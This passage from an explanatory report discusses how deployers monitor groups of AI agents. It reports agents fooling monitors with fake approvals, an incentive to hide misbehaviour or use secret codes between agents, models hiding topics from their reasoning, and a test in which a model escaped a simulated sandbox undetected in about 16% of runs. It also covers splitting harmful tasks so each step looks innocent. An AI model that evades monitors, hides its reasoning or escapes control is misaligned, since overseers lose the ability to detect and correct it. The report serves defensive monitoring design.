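Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents, and ideally one from a different family. He says that using a different model is usual, but using a different family is not. A model from a second family costs more to run and may be weaker than the best available model, but it matters more that the monitor fails in different situations from the agents than that it performs better overall. This does not fully solve the problem, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and nobody yet knows how far their failures in such situations coincide.

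Agents can also influence a monitor directly, because the monitor has to read what they write. The fake approvals that got past the account-linking system in 18% of sessions worked this way. Anderson considers it an open question whether ideas that spread among agents could also reach their monitors. A deployer can limit the danger by telling the monitor to treat everything in the records as evidence and never as instructions, and by doing part of the monitoring with simple rules that messages can't influence, such as an alert on any write to the package service.

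If a developer penalises agents in training whenever a monitor catches them misbehaving, but misbehaviour still brings high rewards, the agents have an incentive to misbehave less visibly or to help each other hide it. Anderson warns that this could encourage secret codes between agents. Keeping at least one monitor out of training would give the developer a way to notice hidden misbehaviour.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

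Much of the best evidence in this field comes from agents that wrote down their plans, and such evidence may not remain available. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

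*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could probably also make a simple plan without leaving any trace.

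Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.

Another test had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them. The monitor nearly always detected attempts when escaping required the most complex series of actions.

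These tests concern single agents, but the trend matters more for groups. When a monitor can't read agents' reasoning, it has to rely on their actions, and if a harmful task is divided well, each action looks innocent on its own. Methods that rely on links between agents, such as labels on delegated work and records of who reads which folder, don't need the chain of thought, so they lose less effectiveness as it becomes less informative. OpenAI's test is a reason to run per-instance monitors now, but the agents of 2028 may not describe their plans as openly as those of July 2026.

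### The privacy cost of linking tasks

The more a monitor looks beyond a single trajectory, the more it reveals about users. A monitor that links accounts keeps part of one person's conversation and may show it to a model, and later to an employee, because it resembles another user's. If each of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example came with 20 related records, reviewers could open as many as 20,000 records that contain nothing wrong.

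Linking accounts can also harm the people who use them. Forty students on the same security course will send similar requests from forty accounts in the same week, which looks like a distributed attack. Lawyers, journalists and doctors have more reason than most to worry about a system that compares their work with other people's, and may stop using it for legitimate tasks.

A company can store embeddings instead of text to protect users' privacy, but *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed that short passages can often be reconstructed from their embeddings. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024 for studying how people use Claude, provides more protection. It summarises conversations, groups the summaries, removes private details and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. This works well for learning what people generally do, but analysts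 might not see an attack spread over five accounts, because the group could fall below the minimum.

The privacy risk depends on whose tasks the monitor links. The refund company owns every agent in its tree, so it learns little new about customers by linking the agents' tasks, and it should do so routinely. A provider that links different customers' accounts combines the records of people who never agreed to share anything with each other. The provider could link accounts only for dangerous subjects such as hacking, delete stored requests after a few weeks, hide names until a reviewer has confirmed a problem, and have an outside auditor check how often staff open harmless records. If it deletes requests that soon, though, the monitor would miss an attacker who spreads the work over several months.
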